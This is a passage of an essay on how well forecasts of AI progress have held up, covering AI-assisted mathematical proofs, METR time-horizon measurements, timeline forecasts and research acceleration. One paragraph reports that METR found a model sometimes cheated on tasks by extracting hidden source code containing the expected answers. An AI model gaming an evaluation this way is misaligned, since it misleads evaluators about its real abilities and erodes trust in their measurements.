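Mathematicians were surprised as well. On October 6, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says he had never expected to see even this weaker result in his lifetime.

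People did some of the work, so the panel's phrase about substantial help was sensible. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, a Spanish mathematician, developed a new approach to the fluid equations in his 2021 dissertation. With his former supervisor, Diego Córdoba, he built solutions from an infinite series of layers. By 2023 they had shown that a related set of equations could reach infinite speed, but only if the fluid was pushed by a force too irregular for the prize problem. Both AI-assisted teams working on these equations relied on that method. It is another example of Rosenberg's complementary invention, and a forecast based only on the progress of AI models would have missed it.

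The Riemann proof was also joint work. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Levent Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge says he does not yet fully understand. The result is unusually easy to check, and few forecasts about technology can be settled as clearly. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs checked the logic.

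Another of the panel's 2025 forecasts now looks poor. On average, the experts gave a 28% chance that AI in 2030 would still be close to its 2025 level, but the models of 2026 are already far beyond that level.

### The length of tasks

The panel has also forecast results on a widely quoted measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's "80% time horizon" is the length of task it completes with 80% probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people, not the model.

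When the Forecasting Research Institute began its panel survey of April and May 2026, the best published horizon was 1.5 hours. The survey asked what the best would be by the end of the year, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, 18 minutes short of the experts' median for December.

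The median expert also expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. METR's data had shown the horizon doubling about every four months. If that pace had continued from May, it would have passed eight hours in late October 2026 and would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year.

Other forecasters expected progress too soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included a curve on which the horizon grew faster over time. A commenter in the 2025 LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* read the curve as reaching about four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 25 minutes, and the commenter doubted that any model would be eight times better by December. None was, but the Mythos preview was more than seven times better by the following May, so the curve was off by only months.

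It is hard to score these forecasts exactly since then, because the measure has become less reliable. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer (METR, 2026). When METR counted such attempts as failures, the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was 11.3 hours, with a range from 5 to 40. When METR counted them as successes, it was more than 270 hours. Neither figure can be compared directly with the panel's forecasts, which were for the 80% horizon, a shorter length.

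Equal multiples on the scale do not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because some of the early growth in the horizon was easy, the trend was partly misleading for forecasters who extended it. The gains of 2026 were in the harder range.

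Work inside companies is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. It was 79% for monitoring a training run but 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He is right about the level, since 46% is well below 80%. But success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so OpenAI's figures do not support the idea that progress in real work is slow.

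### Current timelines

Forecasters disagree much more about when AI will replace people in general. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, brought its dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The researcher Ege Erdil gave later dates on November 27 in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The table compares both sets of dates with the expert panel's answers from the spring.

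| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a large deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an "intelligence explosion" | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
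| Panel, experts | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Panel, superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

These forecasts are not exactly comparable, because they concern different events and the panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics. Still, the AI Futures Project's odds for 2028 are at least as high as any Erdil gives for 2029. Erdil seems cautious by comparison, but expects full automation ten years before the panel's median expert expects general intelligence.

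The change at the AI Futures Project rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The best-known estimate of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the abilities of Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up. Its staff had not expected this, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

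Whether a doubling leads to an explosion depends on what AI cannot speed up. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the time in a research project goes on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5) = about 1.8 times

and even infinitely fast thinking would only double it. If waiting takes a tenth of the time, the limit is ten times. Erdil has argued since 2025 that AI research needs scarce computing power for experiments as well as ideas, which would keep the limit low. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the point on which the two forecasts most clearly differ.

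### Abilities and their consequences

Wells forecast the bomb and got its political consequences wrong. Most good technology forecasts have been of this kind, because an ability can be tested and usually improves along a visible trend. A consequence also depends on other inventions, prices, laws and what people decide to do. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI can do a certain job by 2030, and, if it can, a 70% chance that it is cheap enough. Suppose the law then permits it with 70% probability and customers accept it with 70%. The chance of the whole sequence is

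0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24%

although every step is likely.

The gap appears even in tests of ability when the tasks are less clearly defined. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's time horizon measure in November. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, and models still do better at coding than at tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI abilities, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

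Forecasts of consequences are also harder to score. The panel's median expert forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. The organisers told respondents that the starting figure was 2%, but a later version of the study behind that figure put it between 1.6% and 6.6%. Researchers who are unsure of today's value by a factor of four will have trouble judging the forecast in 2030. The panel also forecast $260 billion of private investment in AI, using a series that leaves out spending by publicly traded companies, so even an exactly correct forecast might reveal little about total investment.

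The experts disagreed widely about new medicines. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to account for more than half of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than a tenth.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about a technology can affect its development. Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power helped prompt Leo Szilard to think of the nuclear chain reaction, which proved Rutherford wrong. In 1939 Szilard, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first, drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger. Germany never came close to a bomb, but that fear helped start the American programme.

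Something similar happened with the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI admits that it began its attempt after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician, had already solved a Millennium Prize Problem. They had not quite done so, but the rumours led OpenAI to spend several million dollars on computing, according to an estimate by one of its researchers, and the problem was solved.

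A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but fewer than ten did. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 partly because they shared his fear, and the treaty may have kept the number down, though some countries might never have built a bomb anyway.

This makes the most alarming forecasts about AI hard to score fairly. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing progress. If governments or companies slow it, perhaps because of such warnings, and 2027 passes without the machines the project describes, the forecast will not have been tested.
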